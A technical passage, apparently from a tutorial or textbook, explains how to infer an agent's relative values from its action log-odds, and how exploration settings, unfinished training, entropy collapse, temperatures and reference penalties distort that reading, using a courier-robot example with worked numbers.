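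DQN (deep Q-network) learns action values and leaves exploration to a separate epsilon-greedy rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that $\varepsilon$ often falls during training and that evaluation usually runs at a small $\varepsilon$ or none. In the Atari experiments of *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), some agents trained with $\varepsilon$ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 over 4 million frames and were evaluated at 0.001. For a courier robot choosing between two routes, the log-odds of taking the higher-valued route would be 5.29 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 7.60 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, however much the routes' values differed. Someone comparing the robot's choices at the two settings could easily mistake the lower $\varepsilon$ for a stronger preference.

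Default exploration settings also matter. In the widely used library Stable-Baselines3, the default schedule in *Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn* lowers $\varepsilon$ from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then holds it there, for an average of 0.0975 over the whole run. Even if the courier ranked its two routes correctly from the first trip, it would take the worse one on 4.9% of training trips, which looks just like the 95/5 split of a softmax robot with a gap of 3.

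The same code keeps exploring after training unless the caller sets `deterministic=True`, so a deployed robot may still take random routes. When several copies of the environment run in parallel, a single random draw at each step decides for all of them whether to explore. Exploratory choices are therefore clustered, so a standard error that assumes independent choices is too small.

PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the probabilities directly. It samples actions from the softmax over the network's logits, so there is no separate $\varepsilon$ to find. It then makes an action more likely if its *advantage* is positive, meaning it did better than the policy's average. Training may also use an entropy coefficient, but many implementations rescale the advantages within each batch, and then the coefficient is not a temperature in units of reward.

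Soft actor-critic includes entropy in its action values, so an action's value rises with the randomness it permits later. It usually controls continuous quantities such as a steering angle, for which the analyst compares probability densities instead of probabilities. Many versions tune the temperature automatically, so the analyst will find its final value in the logs, not the configuration file.

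A language model normally starts reinforcement learning with strong leanings from its earlier training. If a reference penalty keeps it near that starting point, the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. In log-odds, for a reference policy $\pi_0$,

$$\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \ln\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

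Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model takes the ring road on 20% of busy days (log-odds of −1.39). The gap of 3 raises the trained model's log-odds to 1.61, or 83%. Treating 1.61 as the gap gives a price of 1.31, but subtracting the reference model's log-odds first gives the true gap of 3 and the correct price of 2. The need for this subtraction is a good reason to keep the first checkpoint.

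GRPO (group relative policy optimization), now a common method for training language models to reason, can remove the size of the gap altogether. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose only two routes are available and each always earns the same reward. If a share $p$ of the group takes the better one and the gap is $\Delta$, its advantage is

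$$\frac{\Delta(1-p)}{\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The reward gap between the routes cancels, so a prompt where they differ by one minute and a prompt where they differ by one battery unit would give the model identical updates. An analyst comparing the log-odds on the two prompts would then infer an exchange rate of one minute per battery unit at every stage of training. If rewards are noisy, or a group contains three or more distinct outcomes, the updates retain some information about the gap.

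### Randomness left over from unfinished training

An agent trained without an entropy bonus, a reference penalty or any $\varepsilon$ can still behave randomly for a long time because learning is gradual. The two-action case has an exact solution.

Give each route its own logit $\theta$, and let training follow the exact gradient of expected reward. This is the update that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed:

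$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Let $\pi$ be the probability of the better route and $\Delta$ its advantage over the other in reward. The better route's logit rises by $\eta\Delta\pi(1-\pi)$ and the worse one's falls by the same amount, so each update raises the log-odds $x$ by $2\eta\Delta\pi(1-\pi)$. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, has the same expression for the average movement when rewards are noisy.

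Now let time $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. For a softmax policy, $\pi(1-\pi)$ equals $1/(2 + 2\cosh x)$, where $\cosh x = (e^x + e^{-x})/2$. With small steps this gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\Delta}{1+\cosh x}.$$

Moving the terms in $x$ to one side and integrating from equal starting odds, $x = 0$, gives

$$x + \sinh x = \Delta\, t,$$

where $\sinh x = (e^x - e^{-x})/2$.

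This affects the estimate of how many minutes a battery unit is worth. Suppose training visits two junctions equally often. At the first, the routes differ only by one minute, so the gap is 1. At the second, they differ only by one battery unit, so the gap is 2. If the policy is a converged softmax, dividing the second junction's log-odds by the first's gives the correct estimate of 2 minutes, because the temperature cancels.

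| Time | Log-odds, gap of 1 | Log-odds, gap of 2 | Price read from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 3.50 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 5.24 | 5.96 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 7.59 | 8.29 | 1.09 |

The reading is right at the beginning and gets worse as the robot improves. Early on, $\sinh x$ is close to $x$, so the log-odds are about half the gap multiplied by the training time, which keeps them proportional to the gaps. Later, the robot rarely tries the worse route, so the updates shrink and the log-odds approach $\ln(2\Delta t)$. Doubling the gap then adds only $\ln 2$, or 0.69, however long training continues.

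An analyst who knew that training had gone exactly like this could undo its effect by calculating $x + \sinh x$ from the log-odds $x at each junction and dividing one result by the other. At time 100 this gives 200/100, or 2, because the learning rate and the number of updates cancel out. But $\sinh x$ magnifies errors, so an error of 0.1 in one of the log-odds changes the ratio by about 10%.

At a learning rate of 0.01, "time 100" is 10,000 updates. A policy that stores the log-odds as a single parameter, instead of one logit for each action, learns half as fast, so the right-hand side becomes $\Delta t/2$.

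Late in training, the robot loses about $1/(2t)$ points of reward per trip compared with always taking the better route. At the learning rate of 0.4 used by Mei and colleagues, that is $1.25/n$ after $n$ updates. This falls between the lower bound of $\Delta^2/(6n)$ and the upper bound of $20/n$ that they proved for two actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They also showed that with an entropy bonus, the policy instead converges exponentially fast to a softmax policy.

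With three actions, a partly trained policy can even rank them wrongly. Mei and colleagues ran the exact update on rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 from two similar starting points. Starting with 5% on the best action, 1% on the second best and 94% on the worst, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With the 5% and the 1% swapped, it first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes multi-step problems in which softmax policy gradient needs exponential time or longer to get close to the optimum.

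Real training estimates the gradient from sampled actions, which adds noise. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove for a continuous-time model that the policy still reaches the best action at any constant learning rate. But this result describes the limit, and engineers stop training well before it. Lattimore cites earlier work showing that, for two actions, learning can go badly wrong once the learning rate exceeds the gap between their mean rewards. Training noise is therefore most harmful when actions are nearly tied, which is also the case that matters to an analyst looking for indifference.

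### States that training rarely reached

In a problem with many states, Mei and colleagues' gradient for each logit is also multiplied by the share of discounted time the agent spends in that logit's state. The courier's deliveries end after one choice, so this share is proportional to how often training presents the state.

Suppose two depots both have the busy-day gap of 3. At the first, training has reached time 100 and the log-odds are 6.38. The second comes up a thousandth as often, so its training has reached only time 0.1, where the log-odds are 0.15 and the split is 54/46. An analyst who assumed a softmax policy at temperature 1 would infer a price of 3.69 at the first depot and 0.57 at the second. The robot has had almost no chance to learn the difference at the second depot, so the near-even split there isn't good evidence of indifference. If a state never comes up, its gradient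 is exactly zero and the policy there stays as it was at the start.

The agent's own learning can also stop it from visiting a state. Once the courier avoids the hill, it gets no more experience at the junctions along the hill road, and its probabilities there stay roughly where they were on its last visits. Total visit counts can hide this, because most of the visits may date from early in training. Separate counts for each stretch of training are better because they show when the visits stopped.

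These results assume a tabular policy, which stores each state's probabilities separately. In a neural network, states share weights, so the probabilities at a depot the robot has never visited can move far from their starting values because of what it learned at a similar one. An uneven split in a rarely visited state is then an extrapolation from other states, and the analyst shouldn't treat it as a learned preference any more than an even split.

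The starting probabilities don't have to be even, either. A courier that first learned by imitating an older fleet may start at 80/20 and stay there in every state that later training rarely visits. Comparing the final policy with the first checkpoint will reveal this. If a state has few visits and its log-odds have barely changed, the split was inherited from the starting policy.

### Entropy collapse in language models

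Reinforcement learning usually makes language models much less random, and quickly. Researchers call this *entropy collapse* and measure it with the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is zero when the model is certain of every token.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no reference penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero.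 The decline was slower in the single run that *What Broke & Why* describes, where a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

For a sense of scale, imagine that those last two figures described one choice between two routes. An entropy of 0.188 is a 95.3/4.7 split and 0.070 is a 98.7/1.3 split, so the log-odds would have gone from 3.0 to 4.3. Anyone reading them as a gap at a fixed temperature would report that the gap had grown by more than 40%, with the reward unchanged. (The real figures average over every token the agent writes, so they don't show what happened to any particular decision.)

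The cause resembles the one in the two-route derivation. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to reproducing Cui and colleagues' runs, explains that rewarding an already likely action concentrates the policy, while rewarding a rare one spreads it out. The first effect dominates, even though GRPO's advantages average zero within each group. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) found that the model was consistently more confident in its better answers than in its worse ones, and that this confidence amplifies the change in entropy.

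Settings unrelated to the reward can change whether entropy rises or falls during training. PPO and GRPO *clip* their updates, which limits how much one batch of data can change an action's probability. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.28, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. Making more updates from each batch sped up whichever change was already happening, and less varied training data generally lowered entropy. So two models trained with identical rewards can have very different log-odds, and knowing only the entropy coefficient isn't enough to explain the difference.

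Training can make a model more confident without making it better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. After GRPO training, both averages had risen and the difference between them had shrunk. An entropy bonus reduced the effect, and an entropy penalty made it worse. These are averages over long answers, not the odds between two options, but they count against treating a collapsed model's large log-odds as evidence of large gaps in value.

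It is also unclear whether low entropy shows that learning is complete. Cui and colleagues fitted performance $R$ to entropy $H$ as $R = -a e^{H} + b$ and concluded that models trade entropy for performance until no entropy is left. But when Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a mathematics competition kept improving and overtook that of the run without the bonus. The trade-off therefore seems specific to training without entropy control, and an analyst can't use entropy alone to judge how far training has gone.

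### How equally good options drift apart

Log-odds can also become large when the gap is zero. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) points out that when the reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 otherwise, the objective does not depend on how the model divides its probability among correct answers. In a small simulation with three correct answers, GRPO still put nearly all the probability on one of them. When the three started equal, the winner was whichever answer happened to come up most often in the early samples.

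In the courier example, the ring road and the hill are worth the same on a clear day. We add a much worse third route and start the robot with a probability of 37.5% on the ring road and 31.25% on each of the others. The exact update moves each logit in proportion to the route's probability, so the ring road's logit rises faster than the hill's, even though the two earn the same reward. When the bad route's probability has fallen to about 0.02%, the ring road has 86% and the hill 14%. The log-odds between them have grown from 0.18 to 1.79, and reading the policy at temperature 1 gives a price of 2.90.

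Sampling makes the loss hard to reverse. Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, so a correct answer with a probability of 1% would appear in fewer than one group in twelve. In the other groups, it would receive no reward.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) disagrees in part, finding that GRPO preserves the ratio between two correct answers on average and that the ratio drifts only through chance in sampling. The difference probably comes from how each paper models an update. In Lochab and colleagues' model, as in the courier example, likelier answers get larger changes to their logits, while in the other model the ratio changes only if the two answers score differently. A real network may not follow either model exactly. Under both accounts, an even split can become uneven without any difference in value.

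Training can also settle arbitrarily on one of two nearly equal actions. Lattimore analyses a problem with two good actions of almost equal value and several much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, training "picks a winner" between the good two at random while it is eliminating the rest, and may pick the slightly worse one. Retraining from several random seeds is a useful check if the budget allows. A sizeable difference in value should favour the same action in most runs, whereas an arbitrary winner will change from one run to the next.

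### Comparing checkpoints

An analyst with several checkpoints can test whether randomness is left over from unfinished training or maintained by something in the objective. Leftover randomness keeps shrinking as training continues, while randomness maintained by an entropy bonus settles at a fixed level.

For two routes and an entropy bonus with temperature $\tau$, Mei and colleagues' regularized update changes the earlier equation to

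$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\Delta - \tau x}{1 + \cosh x},$$

which stops when $x = \Delta/\tau$. The table gives the courier's probability of taking the hill on a busy day, when the gap is 3. The last column is for a depot that comes up a thousandth as often.

| Time | No bonus | Entropy bonus, $\tau = 1$ | No bonus, rarely visited depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4% | 25.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 6.7% | 49.6% |
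| 100 | 0.17% | 4.7% | 46.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.017% | 4.7% | 21.4% |

The test plots the network's log-odds, measured in the same states at each checkpoint, against the logarithm of training time. The checkpoints should be spaced by a constant factor, such as every doubling of training time. The log-odds in the first column eventually rise by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training, while those in the second level off at 3.

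A reference penalty should also produce a plateau. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the share of a language model's probability that falls on wrong answers. Without the penalty, that share goes to 0 or 1, depending on how reliable the reward is, but any positive penalty makes it settle at a single stable point in between.

However, a flat line isn't enough to establish regularization. The rarely visited depot looks settled at 50% over the first two checkpoints, and only by checking the visit counts can we tell that no learning has happened there yet. A learning rate that falls to zero also flattens every curve, so the curves should be plotted against the cumulative sum of the learning rates rather than the number of updates.

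A rising line doesn't rule out regularization either, because engineers sometimes reduce the entropy coefficient during training. Mei and colleagues consider a coefficient, or temperature, proportional to $1/\log t$. If a policy kept up with the changing optimum, its log-odds would grow with the logarithm of time, as they do with leftover randomness, and the analyst would have to look up the coefficient's schedule to tell the two apart. Raising the sampling temperature during training is a separate intervention, which delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it, according to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

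In large models, an entropy bonus may fail to produce a plateau. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that adding one directly to GRPO made entropy explode and the policy unstable. Adaptive versions, like the one Jin and colleagues used, keep the average entropy over all tokens near a target. The log-odds of a single decision can still move, so the analyst should plot them directly.

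If only the final model is available, the analyst can resume training from it with the original settings and see whether the log-odds keep growing.

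## Reading prices when the entropy temperature is unknown

An analyst can start turning log-odds into values once the training records show that an entropy bonus produced the courier's randomness and the checkpoints show that its log-odds have levelled off. The conversion depends on the temperature, which the records may not include. A price is a ratio of two value gaps, so the temperature often cancels out, but in several common situations it doesn't.

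### From the soft Bellman equation to log-odds

Entropy regularization pays the agent $\tau$ points for each unit of entropy at every step, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out what the best policy looks like under this objective. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

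$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

and $V$ is now a *soft value*, which counts entropy as well as reward. The agent picks the probabilities $m(a)$ that make this total as large as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_m \sum_a m(a)\big[Q(s,a) - \tau \ln m(a)\big].$$

This is the soft Bellman equation. The term $-\tau\ln m(a)$ is the bonus, because the average of $-\ln m(a)$ is the policy's entropy.

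One way to solve it is to try the softmax policy $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}$ over all actions $b$. Taking logarithms gives $Q = \tau\ln\pi + \tau\ln Z$, and putting this into the sum gives

$$\sum_a m(a)\big[Q(s,a) - \tau \ln m(a)\big] = \tau\ln Z - \tau\sum_a m(a)\ln\frac{m(a)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $m$ and $\pi$. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the softmax policy is the unique maximum and $V(s) = \tau\ln Z$. Rearranging gives $\tau\ln\pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. The state's value is the same for every action, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

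$$\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\tau}.$$

On a busy day, a courier that always took the ring road would earn −16. At temperature 1, the softmax policy takes that road 95.3% of the time. This lowers the average reward to −16.14 but adds an entropy bonus of 0.19, for a soft value of −15.95.

### What cancels and what doesn't

As with the 95/5 split earlier, log-odds determine the size of a gap only relative to the temperature. They do give the gap's sign, and the ratio of two gaps if both have the same temperature. At the two junctions in the training example, the routes differ by only one minute (a gap of 1) or by only one battery unit (a gap of 2).

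| Temperature at the minute junction | Temperature at the battery junction | Log-odds, one minute | Log-odds, one battery unit | Price read from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the temperatures differ, the reading is the true price multiplied by the minute junction's temperature and divided by the battery junction's.

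Economists have long read prices this way from surveys and travel records. They fit a softmax model, which they call a logit, with a coefficient for each attribute of an option, and divide one coefficient by another to get a *willingness to pay*. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, shows that the data identify only the product of each coefficient and a scale parameter, the inverse of the temperature, which cancels when they divide. Researchers usually set the scale to 1, but Bierlaire warns that it still exists and matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. An analyst with the right price for the courier could still badly mispredict its choices at another temperature.

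Another option is to fix a coefficient instead of the scale. *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, an EPFL tutorial on estimating travel choices, sets the cost coefficient to −1, which puts utility in Swiss francs and leaves the scale to be estimated. For the courier, fixing the coefficient on minutes at −1 makes the battery coefficient the signed price and puts the temperature in minutes. This only changes the units, so a robot with twice the reward on everything and twice the temperature would give the same estimates. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, correct colleagues who believe that a model written directly in willingness to pay is free of scale. The scale is still present in the size of the unexplained part of each choice.

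When the temperature is unknown, one choice that trades minutes against battery isn't enough to find a price unless the robot splits evenly between the options. The earlier robots with prices of 2 and 5 showed this. On the clear day, the log-odds are $(2p - 4)/\tau$, where $p$ is the price. An even split makes them 0, so the price is 2 at any temperature above zero. An indifference point is therefore useful, provided that the even split comes from a softmax policy.

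A high temperature makes the price much harder to measure, though it doesn't bias it. At temperature 1, a hundred trips through each of the two junctions give the price a standard error of about 0.55. At temperature 10, the log-odds are only 0.1 and 0.2, and the same precision takes about 6,700 trips through each. With only a hundred, the estimated log-odds at the minute junction would be negative about three times in ten, which would usually give the price the wrong sign. Hess and Train describe a related problem in surveys, that the mean willingness to pay is undefined if the distribution of people's price coefficients overlaps zero. Averaging the separate price estimates of many high-temperature robots is therefore a bad idea.

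### When the temperatures differ

Two comparisons may have different temperatures because they come from different robots, checkpoints with different entropy coefficients, or language-model samples with different decoding settings. Researchers who study human choices call this *scale heterogeneity*. According to Hess and Train, it arises because some people respond more than others to factors that the researcher left out. Those people look more random, and all their coefficients shrink together.

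Comparing raw coefficients is then misleading. A robot with log-odds of 2 and 4 at the two junctions seems to care twice as much about its battery as a robot with log-odds of 1 and 2, but both will give up exactly two minutes for a unit of battery. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments to show that reported parameters can vary with arbitrary decisions about normalization, and they list published papers that made this mistake.

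The remedy is to estimate the ratio of the temperatures along with the preferences. In a paper for the 1992 World Conference on Transport Research, Bradley and Daly multiply the utilities in one dataset by a factor $\theta$, chosen so that the random errors have the same variance in both datasets. For a softmax policy, $\theta$ is the ratio of the two temperatures. An analyst can estimate $\theta$ only if some comparison appears in both datasets.

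Suppose the minute junction's data come from temperature 1 and the battery junction's from temperature 0.5, so the estimated price is 4. The analyst also finds a one-minute comparison in the second dataset, with log-odds of 2 instead of the first dataset's 1. The ratio of these log-odds gives $\theta = 2$, and dividing 4 by $\theta$ gives the correct price of 2. The method assumes that the underlying preferences are the same in both datasets. Davis, Burton and Kragt mention a similar model in their working paper, for groups of people with the same preferences but different error variance.

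It is harder to tell what varies across a whole fleet. Suppose half the robots have log-odds of 1 and 2 and the other half have 2 and 4. The fleet could have two temperatures, or one temperature and two reward functions, one of which weights both goods twice as heavily. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* introduced a model meant to allow for both kinds of variation and tested it on ten datasets. Hess and Train object that nothing in the data separates the two. The model's usual form has only one parameter for scale, and that parameter absorbs any tendency for the coefficients to rise and fall together, whatever its cause. They give the example of appliance buyers. Some respond strongly to both rebates and cheap financing, while others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates, and a researcher can observe only the net correlation between the two responses.

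Zhu and colleagues' method for storks avoids the problem by fixing the overall size of each reward, so doubling every reward counts as a change in temperature.

Someone who wants only the price can ignore this dispute, since both halves of the fleet have a price of 2 on either account. But the analyst has to calculate it before pooling. If the two halves share one log, the average probabilities at the junctions are 80.6% and 93.1%, with log-odds of 1.42 and 2.61, and the price reads as 1.83. (All these readings also assume an exactly softmax policy, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much departure from such assumptions an inferred reward can tolerate.)

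### Automatically tuned temperatures

In soft actor-critic, engineers often choose how random the policy should be and let training find the temperature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, introduced this version because a badly chosen fixed temperature could ruin performance. It maximises expected reward subject to the constraint that average entropy is at least a target $\bar{H}$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier to it:

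$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\tau \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \tau\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{entropy}] - \bar{H}\big).$$

The multiplier takes the place of the temperature, so the best policy is again a softmax at temperature $\tau$. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes a rule that raises the temperature during training when the policy has too little entropy and lowers it when the policy has more than required.

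A multiplier of this kind is a shadow price, here the amount of reward given up for the last unit of entropy. Moving a tenth of a percentage point of the courier's busy-day probability from the ring road to the hill loses 0.003 points of reward. At a 95/5 split, it also adds about 0.003 to the entropy, so the shadow price and the temperature are both 1.

If every reward is now multiplied by ten, the policy that was best before is still best, because the constraint doesn't depend on reward. Each unit of entropy now requires giving up ten times as much reward, so the temperature rises from 1 to 10. The log-odds stay at 3, although the busy-day gap has gone from 3 to 30. A footnote in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls reward scale the reciprocal of temperature. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance*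 (2023) explains that engineers adjusted randomness in the original algorithm by changing the reward scale, and that they no longer need to.

With this convenience, engineers set the policy's average randomness, so we can't use it to infer how large the value gaps are on average. Two published entropy targets, for example, were not based on what the robots valued. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target to minus the number of action dimensions, which gives −6 for a simulated running robot with six. The target can be negative because entropy for continuous actions uses a probability density. A target of −1 for one dimension matches a uniform choice over about 18% of the range from −1 to 1. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, used about −1.61 per dimension for walking robots, which matches a uniform choice over a tenth of the range.

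Differences between states are still informative, because the constraint applies only to the average entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this constraint so that the policy could stay random where the best action is unclear and become nearly deterministic where it is obvious. But the average also makes each state's randomness depend on all the others. Suppose half of the courier's training days are clear and half are busy, and the target entropy is 0.442. At temperature 1, the entropy is 0.693 on clear days and 0.191 on busy days, which averages to the target. If the engineers retrain the courier on busy days only, with the same target and rewards, the temperature has to rise to 1.82 and the busy-day split moves from 95/5 to 84/16. An analyst who assumed a temperature of 1 would conclude that the gap had shrunk from 3 to 1.65.

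Engineers sometimes also put a lower limit on the temperature, which breaks its exact link to reward scale. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains a simulated underwater vehicle to follow pipelines, uses a target entropy of −1.8 and keeps the temperature at or above 0.018. If the temperature would otherwise settle at 0.010, the limit holds it at 0.018 and makes the policy more random than the target requires. Multiplying the rewards by ten would let the temperature settle at 0.10, above the limit, and the policy would become less random.

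The temperature also changes during training. Yu and colleagues report that the official implementation starts it at 1.0 and that it typically falls from there. If the minute comparison comes from a checkpoint at temperature 1 and the battery comparison from a later one at 0.5, the inferred price is again 4. Both comparisons should come from the same checkpoint.

### Values that include future choice

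Even with one temperature throughout, the ratio of log-odds gives a ratio of soft values, and soft values include the entropy that the agent expects to earn later. If a state offers $n$ options that are all worth $x$, its soft value is

$$\tau\ln\big(n\,e^{x/\tau}\big) = x + \tau\ln n.$$

Suppose one exit from the depot leads to ten equivalent lanes and another to a single tunnel, every complete trip earns the same reward, and there is no discounting. The exit to the lanes then has a soft value higher by $\tau\ln 10$. The log-odds of choosing it are this difference divided by the temperature $\tau$, which is $\ln 10$, so the courier picks that exit at odds of 10:1 at any temperature.

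This happens because, with predictable roads and no discounting, the softmax policy in effect chooses among complete trips. The eleven trips have equal reward, so each has a probability of 1/11. Ten of them use the first exit, so the odds of taking it are 10:1. With a discount factor of 0.95 on the later entropy, the odds would be 8.9:1.

An analyst might take this for a real preference, perhaps a dislike of tunnels, and lowering the temperature wouldn't remove it. Lowering the temperature would help when the rewards differ, because the log-odds are then a constant plus the reward gap divided by $\tau$, and only the second term grows as $\tau$ falls.

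The effect can badly distort a price if one of the goods brings more choices. Suppose the courier also picks between two equally good lanes in every minute of driving, and the log records only the route. Each minute subtracts 1 point but adds an entropy bonus of $\tau\ln 2$, so its net penalty is $1 - 0.69\tau$. A battery unit still subtracts 2. The last column shows the reading when the entropy bonus applies only to the state where the agent is choosing, so later lane choices don't count towards a route's value.

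| Temperature | Log-odds, one minute | Log-odds, one battery unit | Price from soft values | Price with a current-state bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.31 | 20 | 2.15 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 4 | 3.06 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2 | 6.52 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 1 | −5.18 | 2 |

At temperature 2, the courier prefers the longer route, because an extra minute earns more in entropy than it costs in time.

Yu and colleagues saw this happen in training. They call the entropy bonus an *entropy reward* when it enters the action values and an *entropy cost* when it affects only the current choice of probabilities. In their simplest test, an agent started at the left end of a row of five positions, lost 0.05 points for each step and finished at the right end. At a fixed temperature of 0.2, a random policy received an entropy bonus of about 0.14 points per step, so the agent did better by never finishing. Standard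 soft actor-critic made almost no progress, while a version with only the entropy cost learned the task. When they let the temperature adjust, the standard version also reached a perfect success rate but needed more training.

In a harder test, a simulated two-legged robot earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 points if it fell. The standard version learned to do the splits and stay on the ground, which made episodes last longer and collected more entropy. The entropy bonus began to decay at about 1.2 million steps, but at two million the robot was still having trouble unlearning this. Future entropy can therefore still affect a policy whose final temperature is low.

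Cao and colleagues observe that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. This fits the lane example because they study tasks that never end, in which every policy collects the same constant forever. A delivery does end, so a constant per minute favours slow routes. Yu and colleagues confirmed the point by removing the end of their five-position row, after which all their versions learned equally good behaviour. Another of their versions subtracts the running average of the entropy reward. That should largely correct for the lanes, where every minute brings the same bonus, but not for the depot exits, where one choice brings more entropy than the other.

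With a current-state bonus, the two depot exits have equal values and the courier splits evenly between them. The courier's values still differ slightly from those of an agent that always acts optimally, because they include the reward lost to later random choices. Arriving at the busy-day choice is worth −16 to an agent that will take the better route. At temperature 1, it is worth −16.14 with a current-state bonus and −15.95 under soft values.

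Performance gives little indication of which type of bonus an agent had. Across a wide range of simulated control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that the entropy cost alone did about as well as the full entropy reward, and sometimes much better. PPO normally uses only the cost, while soft actor-critic normally uses both. To be certain which an agent used, the analyst has to check in the training code whether the value network's target for the next state includes the term $-\tau\ln\pi$.

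Methods for inferring rewards often ignore the fact that the temperature is unknown. Cao and colleagues point out that one popular family of these methods in effect assumes a temperature of 1 and an agent that doesn't look ahead. An analyst who knows the transitions can do better, but even knowing the exact policy and temperature doesn't fully determine the reward.

### Correcting for a reference policy

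A penalty for departing from a reference policy $\pi_0$ fits into the same derivation. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) describes it as a special case of entropy regularization with redefined rewards. To see this, write the penalty with weight $\beta$ and regroup the terms:

$$r - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = \big(r + \beta\ln\pi_0(a)\big) - \beta\ln\pi(a).$$

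The right-hand side is an entropy bonus at temperature $\beta$ for an agent whose reward includes $\beta\ln\pi_0(a)$. The agent's log-odds are therefore the reference policy's log-odds plus the value gap divided by $\beta$, which is the formula already used for language models.

Equal values then produce the reference policy's odds rather than an even split. Suppose the reference policy chooses the ring road over the hill at odds of 4:1. If the trained policy still chooses the ring road 80% of the time, the two routes have equal reward. If it splits 50/50, the hill's reward must be higher by $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.39\beta$, to cancel the starting preference.

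Computing a price requires the same subtraction. Suppose the reference policy favours the faster route at 4:1 at the minute junction and chooses evenly at the battery junction. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy's log-odds are 2.39 and 2, and dividing the second by the first gives a price of 0.84. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are 3.39 and 4, which gives 1.18. Subtracting the reference log-odds of 1.39 from the minute-junction log-odds gives a price of 2 in both cases, because $\beta$ then cancels as the temperature did.

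The subtraction adds sampling error. If the analyst estimates each policy from a hundred choices split about 80/20, the standard error is 0.25 for each log-odds estimate and 0.35 for their difference. Identical 80/20 counts before and after training would then be compatible with a gap of up to about $0.7\beta$ in either direction.

Some training runs combine a reference penalty with a separate entropy bonus at temperature $\tau$. The two entropy terms add up, and the log-odds become

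$$\frac{\text{value gap} + \beta\,\ln(\text{reference odds})}{\beta + \tau}.$$

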